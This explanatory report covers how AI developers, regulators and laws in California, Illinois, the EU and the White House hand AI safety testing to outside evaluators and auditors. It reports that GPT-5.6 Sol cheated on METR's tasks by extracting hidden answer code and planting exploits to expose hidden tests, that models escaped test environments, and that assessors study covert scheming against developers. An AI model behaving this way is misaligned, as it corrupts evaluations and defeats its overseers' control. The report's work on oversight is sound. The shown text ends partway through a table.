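# Outsourcing AI safety evaluations to specialist third parties

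## Who does what when AI testing is outsourced

Developers of advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping an intruder break into a computer network, and for bad behaviour, such as screening job applicants unfairly. These tests require such different skills that no single organisation has them all, so developers, regulators and standards bodies hand part of the work to outside specialists. METR, a research nonprofit, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people overseeing it. SecureBio tests models' knowledge of virology. All three are third-party evaluators, organisations that test AI systems they neither built nor buy.

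People often use the terms evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation interchangeably when discussing outsourced AI testing. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. An audit checks whether a company's practices or claims meet a stated requirement, and may include testing the model. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is a formal statement that an evaluator or certifier is competent to do a particular kind of work. The last three definitions are simplified from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for all industries published by two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC.

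The ISO/IEC definitions classify checks by who does them. The maker's own checks are first-party, a customer's are second-party, and a check is third-party only if the checker is independent of the maker and has no interest as a user. An outside consultant who works on the maker's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work.

AI researchers use some of these words more broadly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation running it, and "verification" for confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training. Its "frontier AI audit" combines the two and requires deep access to non-public information, so it is far more demanding than most of what outside testers do today.

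### An electrical appliance, from standard to certificate

Before a coffee pot is certified for use in a US workplace, a private laboratory tests it against the relevant electrical safety standard. Many of these standards came from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private testing company. If the pot passes, the same laboratory certifies it and authorises the manufacturer to apply the laboratory's mark. The laboratory itself needs approval from OSHA, the federal regulator of workplace safety. OSHA calls this approval "recognition". It is a form of accreditation, and it covers a specified list of test standards, called the laboratory's scope. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a laboratory seeking recognition must show, among other things, that it can test equipment against the standards and that it controls how it identifies and follows up certified products.

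A company can write a standard without having a monopoly on testing to it. UL was once the only body whose approval counted, but according to Arndt, of the rival testing company TÜV SÜD America, 17 laboratories could test and approve products when Arndt was writing. Arndt adds that many people still believe only UL's approval counts because so many standards carry the UL prefix.

A competent laboratory cannot make up for a poor standard. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, gives the hypothetical example of a standard that covers the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord but omits the heating element. A pot could pass every test and still start a fire. Likewise, anyone interpreting an AI model's "pass" needs to know which harms the requirement covered.

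Companies can also set up third-party inspection themselves, without a regulator starting the process. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces the first TÜV inspection body to that association and urges AI companies to build an equivalent before their own first disaster.

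### What it means for a standards body to delegate tests

ISO, the best-known standards body, writes standards but does no testing and issues no certificates. It also forbids anyone to use its logo in connection with certification. ISO does not accredit certifiers either. Separate organisations, usually national ones, do that, and ISO has no control over them, according to ANSI (2010), the American national standards institute. These accreditation bodies now cooperate through an international association called Global ACI.

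So when someone proposes that a standards body should delegate AI safety tests to specialists, the proposal could describe any of three arrangements:

- **The standards body names approved evaluators.** It then acts as an accreditation body as well as an author. It has to judge competence, and it can strike a bad evaluator off its list.
- **The standards body owns a scheme that others run.** A scheme is a rulebook that identifies what to check, against which requirements and by what method. Carnahan and Phelps list standards organisations among the possible owners, next to regulators, certifiers, trade associations and consumer groups. The owner maintains the rules and need not operate the scheme.
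- **A regulator relies on the body's standard.** The regulator, or an accreditation body it trusts, decides who may test. The standards body can revise its text, but it has no hold over the testers. The coffee pot comes closest to this case.

The difference matters most after a test goes wrong, because each version puts a different organisation in charge of removing the evaluator.

For the most capable AI models, all three have lacked a foundation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, acknowledged that technical standards for evaluating such models' dangerous capabilities did not yet exist. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, the British government's AI institute (AISI) had already judged the science too young for an outside evaluation to certify a system as safe.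 Laws and company agreements have since begun to fill some of these gaps, but much outside testing still starts from rules the developer wrote for itself.

### One model through the chain

The evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows each step. The requirement came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own policy on severe risks, which sets capability thresholds. The "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement concerns models that could greatly speed up AI research. METR (2026) carried out the outside evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement.

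OpenAI gave METR access through its programming interface to the final model and to a "railfree" version. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning text it produces before answering. OpenAI also supplied updated answers to a risk questionnaire and a guide to setting up the software around the model.

METR then ran its standard set of software tasks. The result it looks for is a "50% time horizon": the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. Here the test ran into trouble. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer; elsewhere it slipped exploits into its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored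 those episodes:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not reach the Critical threshold, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That may well have been the most sensible reading available, but because it relied partly on the developer's evidence, it is weaker than an independent measurement.

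OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report before publication. METR understood informally that the review was about confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public material, and METR warned readers against treating the exercise as formal oversight. OpenAI had written the threshold and also made the final decision. No certifier or accreditation body was involved.

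### Why developers bring in outsiders

The most obvious reason to outsource testing is expertise. An AI company may have many machine-learning engineers but few people who know how a virology laboratory works or how a criminal group moves through a hospital's network. The Frontier Model Forum considers outsiders particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a developer may lack both the skills and the data.

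Some of the data evaluators need is secret. To judge whether a model would help an attacker, an evaluator needs to know what attackers are trying to do and where they get stuck, and governments hold much of this information. AISI says the special contribution of state evaluators is that they can build national security knowledge into their tests.

Outside evaluators can also be more credible than a developer's own safety team. A developer decides how much caution is enough while racing competitors to market, and Brundage and colleagues describe how this pushes internal safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. They also point to groupthink, the tendency of close-knit teams to explain away warnings. An outsider has less reason to share the team's assumptions, and one who works with several developers can compare them and spread good practice between them.

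As evidence, Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release testing by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, which found safety problems that developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outsiders find real faults, but weaker evidence about how many of those faults the developers would have caught themselves with more time. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote the paper, and these organisations would do more of this work if its recommendations were adopted.

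Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, as in financial auditing, to having governments do all the outside testing. They think most governments would struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists, and that a single tester would concentrate too much power.

### What developers test, and what they hand over

Developers do the core testing themselves. Members of the Frontier Model Forum typically work in two stages. An internal team first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as substantially helping someone build a biological weapon. If it does, the company adds safeguards, tests whether they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders may contribute at either stage, and the Forum distinguishes three functions they can serve.

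*Confirmation* means checking the developer's own work. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model through further training. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company ran these costly experiments itself and asked outside evaluators to review the methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting the suggestions it didn't adopt.

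*Robustness* means testing the same safety claim by a different method, which the outsider chooses. Examples include METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol and the outside evaluations of the earlier GPT-5, which covered long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking. Evaluators of cyber and biological risks tested models both with and without safeguards, because a refusal can hide an ability that a determined user might still access.

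*Supplementation* means lending the developer skills or staff it lacks. OpenAI invited a panel of biology experts to try their own scenarios on a model trained to answer any request, even harmful ones. The experts scored how much the model would help a novice and how much it would help someone with their own expertise. If the developer directs such work, it would count as first-party under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, whoever employs the experts. The work informs the developer but gives the public little extra reason to trust the result.

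The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, and that robustness testing becomes more useful as a model gets close. Its report also sets out what each method can miss:

| Method | What the outsider does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replication (confirmation) | Runs the developer's tests again | Costly, and the developer may be unable to share the original setup |
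| Methodology review (confirmation) | Examines whether the tests measure the right thing | Misses errors that appear only when a test runs |
| Holistic review (confirmation) | Traces the argument from test results to the safety claim | Relies on documents, which may differ from actual operation |
| Open-ended testing (robustness) | Applies its own methods | Quality varies from one evaluator to the next |
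| Adversarial testing (robustness) | Tries to defeat the safeguards | Depends on the testers' skill and imagination |

### The objection that outsiders know too little

Internal teams built the model, watched it train and know where it behaves oddly. An outsider who arrives a few weeks before release may spend much of that time learning what the staff already know. For gpt-oss, OpenAI chose a review over independent tests because few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure and technical skill to run them. Outside evaluators also often have less access than internal teams. At the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators worked with the same public version of a model as ordinary users.

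Outside testing also takes time and money. If only the more careful developers pay for it, they fall behind competitors who don't, and the public is still exposed to the least careful developers' systems.

Advocates of outside testing accept that insiders know more, but they usually answer that outsiders add to internal testing rather than replace it, and that a developer can close much of the gap by sharing what it knows. AISI asked for models without safety training, the ability to switch off safeguards and train the model further, the developer's own test results, and regular conversations with the staff who know the model best. Some of this has since happened. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought.

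Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model comes too late, because a model can do harm inside the developer long before release. The danger depends as much on the developer's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo proposes embedded assessors, outside evaluators whose staff work inside the developer with access similar to an employee's.

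OpenAI began a trial of this in November 2026 with four participants: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training rewards a model for undermining human control and whether such behaviour occurs in internal use. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that the team may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower job, a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which is confirmation in the Forum's sense.

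How well this answers the objection depends on what the assessors can see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme falls far short of that. An outsider who spends six weeks with one set of tests will learn a lot about those tests but much less about what else the staff know.

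## How laws and agreements hand testing to outsiders

OpenAI chose its embedded assessors and agreed the terms of their work with them, and it could have chosen to have none. In 2026, California and Illinois passed laws on outside AI audits, six companies made a related promise to the White House, and the European Union's regulator gained enforceable powers to order its own tests.

| Route | Who picks the evaluator | What the evaluator must show | What it examines | Can the company refuse? | What follows from the report |
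|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | The company, among auditors the state has designated | Expertise, methods and independence | The risks of an AI system | Yes | A court may weigh the audit as evidence |
| California, AB 1405 | The company, among registered auditors | Basic details, then good conduct | Controls needed to comply with state law | Only if no other law requires the audit | The company receives it and need not publish it |
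| Illinois | The company | Competence and no financial ties | Compliance with the state's AI safety law | No, if it is a large developer | Publication with redactions; the state can sue over violations |
| EU, general-purpose models | The European Commission | Expertise and independence | The model | No | Orders to fix or withdraw the model, and fines |
| EU, high-risk systems | The company, among approved bodies | Approval by a national authority | The system and the maker's quality controls | Not where the law requires an outside body | A certificate the maker needs before selling |
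| White House Accord | The company | Independence | Whether the company's safety controls work | Yes | A report to a committee of the company's board |

For the most advanced models, only the EU's power over general-purpose models both binds the company and reaches the model itself.

### California: approved auditors without a state standard

California's SB 813 creates a class of state-approved AI auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026, together with AB 1405, a companion law on registering auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency designates as an IVO an auditor that has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the measures and methods for those assessments.

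The agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application rules and the criteria. The successive texts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show what an applicant will have to send in: its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and enough documentation for the agency to verify the rest. The agency must consider at least four things:

- whether the applicant can assess the risks of a system in operation
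- whether it has staff with enough technical expertise
- how it handles conflicts of interest
- whether it is independent of the companies it assesses

An IVO may take payment from the company under assessment at reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds it must consider include false statements in an application or audit report, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters more here than in most auditing because an evaluator may have access to an unreleased model or notes on how to defeat its safeguards. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any change in its funding or governance relevant to its independence. The first report is due no sooner than a year after designation.

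The agency's role will resemble OSHA's with electrical testing laboratories, except that SB 813 comes with no list of published test standards. Earlier versions of the bill would have created a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission to write two tiers of standards. Its members would have come from large and small AI businesses, academia, civil society, labour and accountancy, plus the Attorney General. "Minimum compliance" standards would have covered what state law requires, and "advanced safety" standards would have applied to systems that go well beyond those requirements. An IVO would have been an auditor with proven expertise in judging the upper tier.

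Legislators removed the commission and both tiers on August 24, 2026, according to a letter dated the next day from the Business Software Alliance (2026), a software trade group. They left in place a duty to "identify and consider" existing standards from governments, standards bodies, auditors and AI companies. Working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise on this.

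California will therefore designate evaluators, but no state body will set the standard they test against. Two IVOs could examine the same model by different methods, reach different conclusions and both keep their designations. This lets methods change as models do, which is valuable because a test can become too easy within months. But an IVO's approval will have no fixed meaning unless the IVO explains what it tested and what it required for approval.

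The incentive to use an IVO also shrank as the bill was revised. An early version of SB 813 had the Attorney General approve private bodies that would certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, its developer would have had an affirmative defence, so proof of certification could defeat the claim. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. The law as enacted makes an audit under an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". It doesn't specify how much weight judges should give the audit, although Brundage and colleagues list clear liability rules among the conditions for AI auditing to work at scale.

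SB 813 does not require any company to hire an IVO, and it expressly bars any reading that would make an audit a condition of developing or running an AI system in California.

### California's register of auditors

AB 1405 regulates people who sell AI audits, whether or not the state has designated them as IVOs. The Government Operations Agency must open a public register by January 1, 2029. From that day nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

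The word "covered" narrows the law considerably. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813's drafters adopted the same definition late. The bill's August 24 text still described an audit of whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Under the final wording, an organisation would apparently not need to register if a developer asked it to measure how well a model writes malware and no law required the test.

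Registration is also much weaker than accreditation, because AB 1405 does not require the agency to assess an auditor's competence before listing it. An auditor supplies its name and contact details, the laws it audits under, any accreditations it already holds, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or valid. The agency publishes all this next to a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

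The law relies instead on rules of conduct. A registered auditor:

- cannot audit a company if it has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably impair its independence (ordinary pay for the audit does not count)
- cannot audit its own work, such as a control it designed for the same company
- cannot assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit
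- must put together a team with the skills the particular audit needs

Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in its audit. Earlier versions barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit ended, but legislators dropped that bar. Under the enacted law, an auditor can give a company a favourable report and start job talks with it as soon as the audit ends. The remaining 12-month rule applies to people who move from the company to the auditor.

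Licensed accountants and their firms can meet most of these requirements by following their profession's code and standards. Complaints about them go to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports to the agency. Accounting firms therefore don't have to follow two sets of rules, and they will probably find it easier to enter the market than a small technical nonprofit that has never dealt with a licensing board.

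Under AB 1405, every audit report must describe its limits, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gap in the evidence, systems or access available. An auditor who saw only the public version of a model would have to report that. But the report goes to the company that commissioned it, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it.

Members of the public can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditing firms may not punish employees who do so. The agency may then investigate, remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors must keep the documents behind their findings for at least ten years, so the records should still be available if an investigation begins years later.

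Virginia considered a stricter requirement for outside testers than either California law. A bill there, summarised in VPAP's *HB797* (2026), would have had the state's information technology agency license IVOs. The legislature turned the bill into a study, directing a joint commission on technology to examine whether an IVO framework was feasible, including whether there are measurable ways to determine levels of AI risk (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Uncodified Acts*, 2026). If the commission favours a framework, it must also assess whether licensing would work and which agency could run it. The commission's report is due by November 1, 2026.

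### Illinois: a compulsory audit of compliance

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. The act made Illinois the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It did not create a list of approved auditors.

"Large frontier developers" must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with its affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous year.

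The audit covers the company's compliance with the part of the Act on safety frameworks and disclosure. A framework is the company's published plan for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The same part of the Act requires a safety summary with each new model, regular reports to the state on risks from internal use, and truthful public statements about all of this.

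An auditor can complete an audit without testing the model. Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside virologists will test every new model before release. The auditor would check whether the tests took place, whether the company responded to the results as promised, and whether the published summary matched them. It would not have to repeat the tests or decide whether they were hard enough. If the framework had promised only a short internal test, a company that ran the test and reported it honestly might still get a clean audit.

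The Act addresses outside testing of the model only through the disclosures it requires from the developer. The developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and its summaries must state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. California and New York have a similar disclosure duty, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a self-described policy commitment.

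Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer picks the auditor, and no agency approves the choice beforehand. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of AI models. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings.

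The law firm Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to meet all the conditions for auditors at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or enough independence from the developers. The firm suggests that companies start looking now and consider cybersecurity auditors who could gain the missing expertise by 2028. The concern seems realistic, because the nonprofits that understand these models best have built their reputations on experiments. The Illinois audit instead requires reading internal records, testing controls and signing an opinion on whether a company followed its own rules.

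The Act entitles auditors to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, so they will see more than most outside evaluators do. The company can require them to read the material on its premises and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These restrictions protect valuable secrets, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a finding later.

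The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and explain any material departures. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail and disclose the audit's methods, its personnel and their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Act doesn't grade audits by depth, so readers will need the section on methods to judge how thorough an audit was. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a scale for grading audits, called "AI Assurance Levels", that would show which conclusions different audits can and cannot support.

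A bad report can give the Attorney General, who alone enforces the Act, a reason to sue, but it does not by itself block a model's release. Levi and colleagues explain that failing to have the audit done is itself a violation, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first offense and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of yearly revenue. Embarrassment in front of customers and investors may matter more, depending on how much of the report is left unredacted.

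The Act also lets the state agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute. A developer that complies with the substitute counts as complying in Illinois. The substitute must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in the Act.

### The European Union: a regulator that can order the test

The EU's AI Act (2024) gives the regulator the choice that the American routes leave to the company. Under Article 92, the European Commission, working through its AI Office, can evaluate a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many kinds of task) if a company's documents are not enough to determine whether it is complying with the Act. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks (the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models), particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel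 of independent experts.

The Commission may appoint outside experts, from that panel or elsewhere, to carry out the evaluation. They must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI providers. The Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. If the results are bad, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds that include refusing access. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine would be €15 million, well over ten times the first Illinois penalty.

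The Commission can order these evaluations, but no rule requires them before each release. Routine outside testing depends more on the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to have qualified independent evaluators test for systemic risks, alongside their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, technical skill in testing models and adequate information security.

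The code has two exceptions. A company may skip the outside test if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It may also skip the test if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is practical while specialists are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help new evaluators get started. The Commission has meanwhile sought its own specialists for each risk through tenders.

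The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants or decides on access to essential services. As in other European product law, a national authority approves private testing and certification organisations, known as notified bodies, and a maker that needs one chooses among them. The notified body examines the technical documentation and the maker's quality controls, can run its own tests, and issues the certificate the maker needs before selling the system.

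Many high-risk systems do not need a notified body. Makers of hiring software, for example, assess themselves. Outside assessment applies to some biometric systems, mainly where the maker has not fully applied a recognised European standard, and to AI in products such as medical devices where existing law already requires a notified body. An amendment in force since July 2026 delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month.

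### Washington: a deadline to hire, but not to finish

The US federal government has no law of this kind. Instead, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

The two-page accord described in Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls for four layers of control. A company first sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team then checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks again. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. The controls have to cover cyber, biological and chemical threats,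 and they should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

The Accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the administration's AI task force met the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and agreed on a timetable. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish any work.

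Under the timetable, companies choose their auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due. This could work well if the auditors help expose gaps in the drafts, though AB 1405 would bar a registered auditor from auditing controls it had materially designed. Companies could also end up hiring auditors before anyone knows exactly what the job requires.

The description of the outsider's job has also changed. In the Accord, the outsider assesses whether a company's controls work. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models, reviewing paperwork or both. A cybersecurity firm, an accounting firm and a laboratory such as METR would each read that phrase differently, and each AI company is free to choose which of them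 to hire.

The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, although the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In its present form, it would fit poorly with Illinois's substitution clause, which applies only to a federal document that requires audits.

Anthropic proposed one such law. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

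### Whether California has moved too early

The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, welcomed the removal of the standards commission but still opposed SB 813. Its main objection is that California is creating a class of approved auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an outside audit or what an audit should evaluate. Audit methods differ by system, risk and purpose, and none has had time to mature. The Alliance argues that designating auditors now may favour existing methods and lead customers to expect a state-approved auditor where another safeguard would work better. It would prefer companies to assess the impact of their own high-risk systems and run risk management programmes. It wants any auditing to build on international standards and accreditation, and considers SB 813's tests of competence inadequate.

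The second complaint, a legal one, is that SB 813 makes an audit relevant in court when it follows an "identified" standard but does not explain who identifies a standard or how. A company that fears a lawsuit may feel it has to buy an audit, so a voluntary system could become compulsory in practice. The Business Software Alliance asked for a clause saying that the lack of an audit cannot by itself establish negligence or fault. The enacted law only partly meets this request. It says that nobody is liable solely for failing to comply with a standard under the law, but a plaintiff could still cite a missing audit as one sign of carelessness among others.

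State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has mostly argued that it is urgent. In his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, he cited new evidence of danger from the most powerful systems, called Washington "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks, and noted that the governor's expert panel had recommended independent evaluation. The release also describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. These points explain why California wanted to act, but they don't address the claim that nobody yet knows how to tell a good AI auditor from a bad one. Newsom called for national rules when he signed the bill.

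The Alliance's argument about timing is weaker than California's law alone suggests. Large developers will need auditors for Illinois from January 1, 2028, the same day California's criteria are due, and under the Accord they will hire auditors a year earlier. Companies will therefore be choosing auditors whether or not a state list exists. Neither state's law mentions the other's, but a company choosing an auditor for Illinois could reasonably treat a California designation as some evidence of competence. That evidence probably won't be available for the first audits, since California can hardly designate anyone before it publishes its criteria.

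The complaint about missing standards is harder to answer, and the August amendments strengthened it. The Alliance objected to the commission that would have written state standards, and now objects that the law relies on undefined standards. Both objections are consistent with its preference for international standards, but the Government Operations Agency still has to judge auditors' methods without an agreed standard.

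## Dividing the tests among specialists

Whichever law or agreement brings in outside evaluators, somebody has to decide what each of them will test. "Is this model safe?" is too broad a question for a contract. The commissioning body, whether a regulator, a standards body or the developer, has to turn it into jobs that particular teams can do:

1. List the harms the model might cause.
2. Group the harms that take the same skills to test. A virologist can judge whether a model helps someone grow a pathogen, but not whether it helps them break into a bank.
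3. Set the access each job needs, including the version of the model, internal documents and time.
4. Name an organisation responsible for each job.
5. Record the harms that no organisation has taken on.

The fifth step is the easiest to skip, because no contractor has a reason to ask for it. If nobody tests for a harm, no report mentions it, and readers may assume that one of the specialists covered it.

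### The European Commission's six lots

In 2025 the Commission's AI Office sought outside help with judging the risks of general-purpose models. In its tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the office divides the work into six lots. Five of them cover one type of risk each:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats
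- cyber offence
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- "sociotechnical" risks, a loose term for harms that arise from how people and institutions use a technology

A contractor in any of these five lots first holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how the harm could come about, write scenarios and set thresholds. These guide the tests. Some tests are new and stay private to the Commission, which makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass them. Others are already public, and the contractor fits them into the same framework. The contractor also writes a standard procedure and a reporting template, carries out larger studies on request, and regularly briefs the office on new models and incidents. Setting thresholds early is sensible because a team may be tempted to move them once it has the results.

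The sixth lot funds shared software, cloud support and methods for testing models as agents, which use tools and take many steps on their own. Without it, each contractor might build its own version, and the differences could affect the scores.

The winner of the CBRN lot then had to divide the work again. CBRN is a convenient category for a regulator, but an expert on viruses may know little about reactors. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, leads the winning consortium, which will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Its partners include SaferAI, GovAI and SecureBio, and SecureBio will develop the biological tests (SecureBio, 2026).

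The Commission's Code of Practice and its tender cover slightly different risks. The Code's signatories must give outside evaluators enough time to test for most systemic risks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) takes these to be CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The tender adds sociotechnical risks, the category most likely to cover discrimination. A developer that hired one evaluator for each of the first four risks could therefore leave discrimination untested.

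Some incidents also fall under two lots. When a model escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's systems, as happened in 2026, a cyber specialist would ask how it got in, while a loss-of-control specialist would ask why it tried and why nobody stopped it. Unless the contracts assign such cases to someone, each team can reasonably leave them to the other.

The whole tender was worth €9,080,000, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Divided equally, that would be about €1.5 million per lot, enough for a small team but not for repeated large experiments with human participants. The AI Office also needs people who can judge the contractors' work. It has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI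 Office*. Most of the unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity, so the office is probably better able to assess the work of its cybersecurity contractor than that of its virologists.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide the work

OpenAI's four embedded assessors all work on alignment and safeguards, so OpenAI divided their jobs by question rather than by type of harm. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of three of the jobs, and Transluce has published its own terms.

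| Assessor | Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would safeguards detect it? | Models at several stages of training, training data, records of flagged behaviour, talks with researchers |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | The model's internals |
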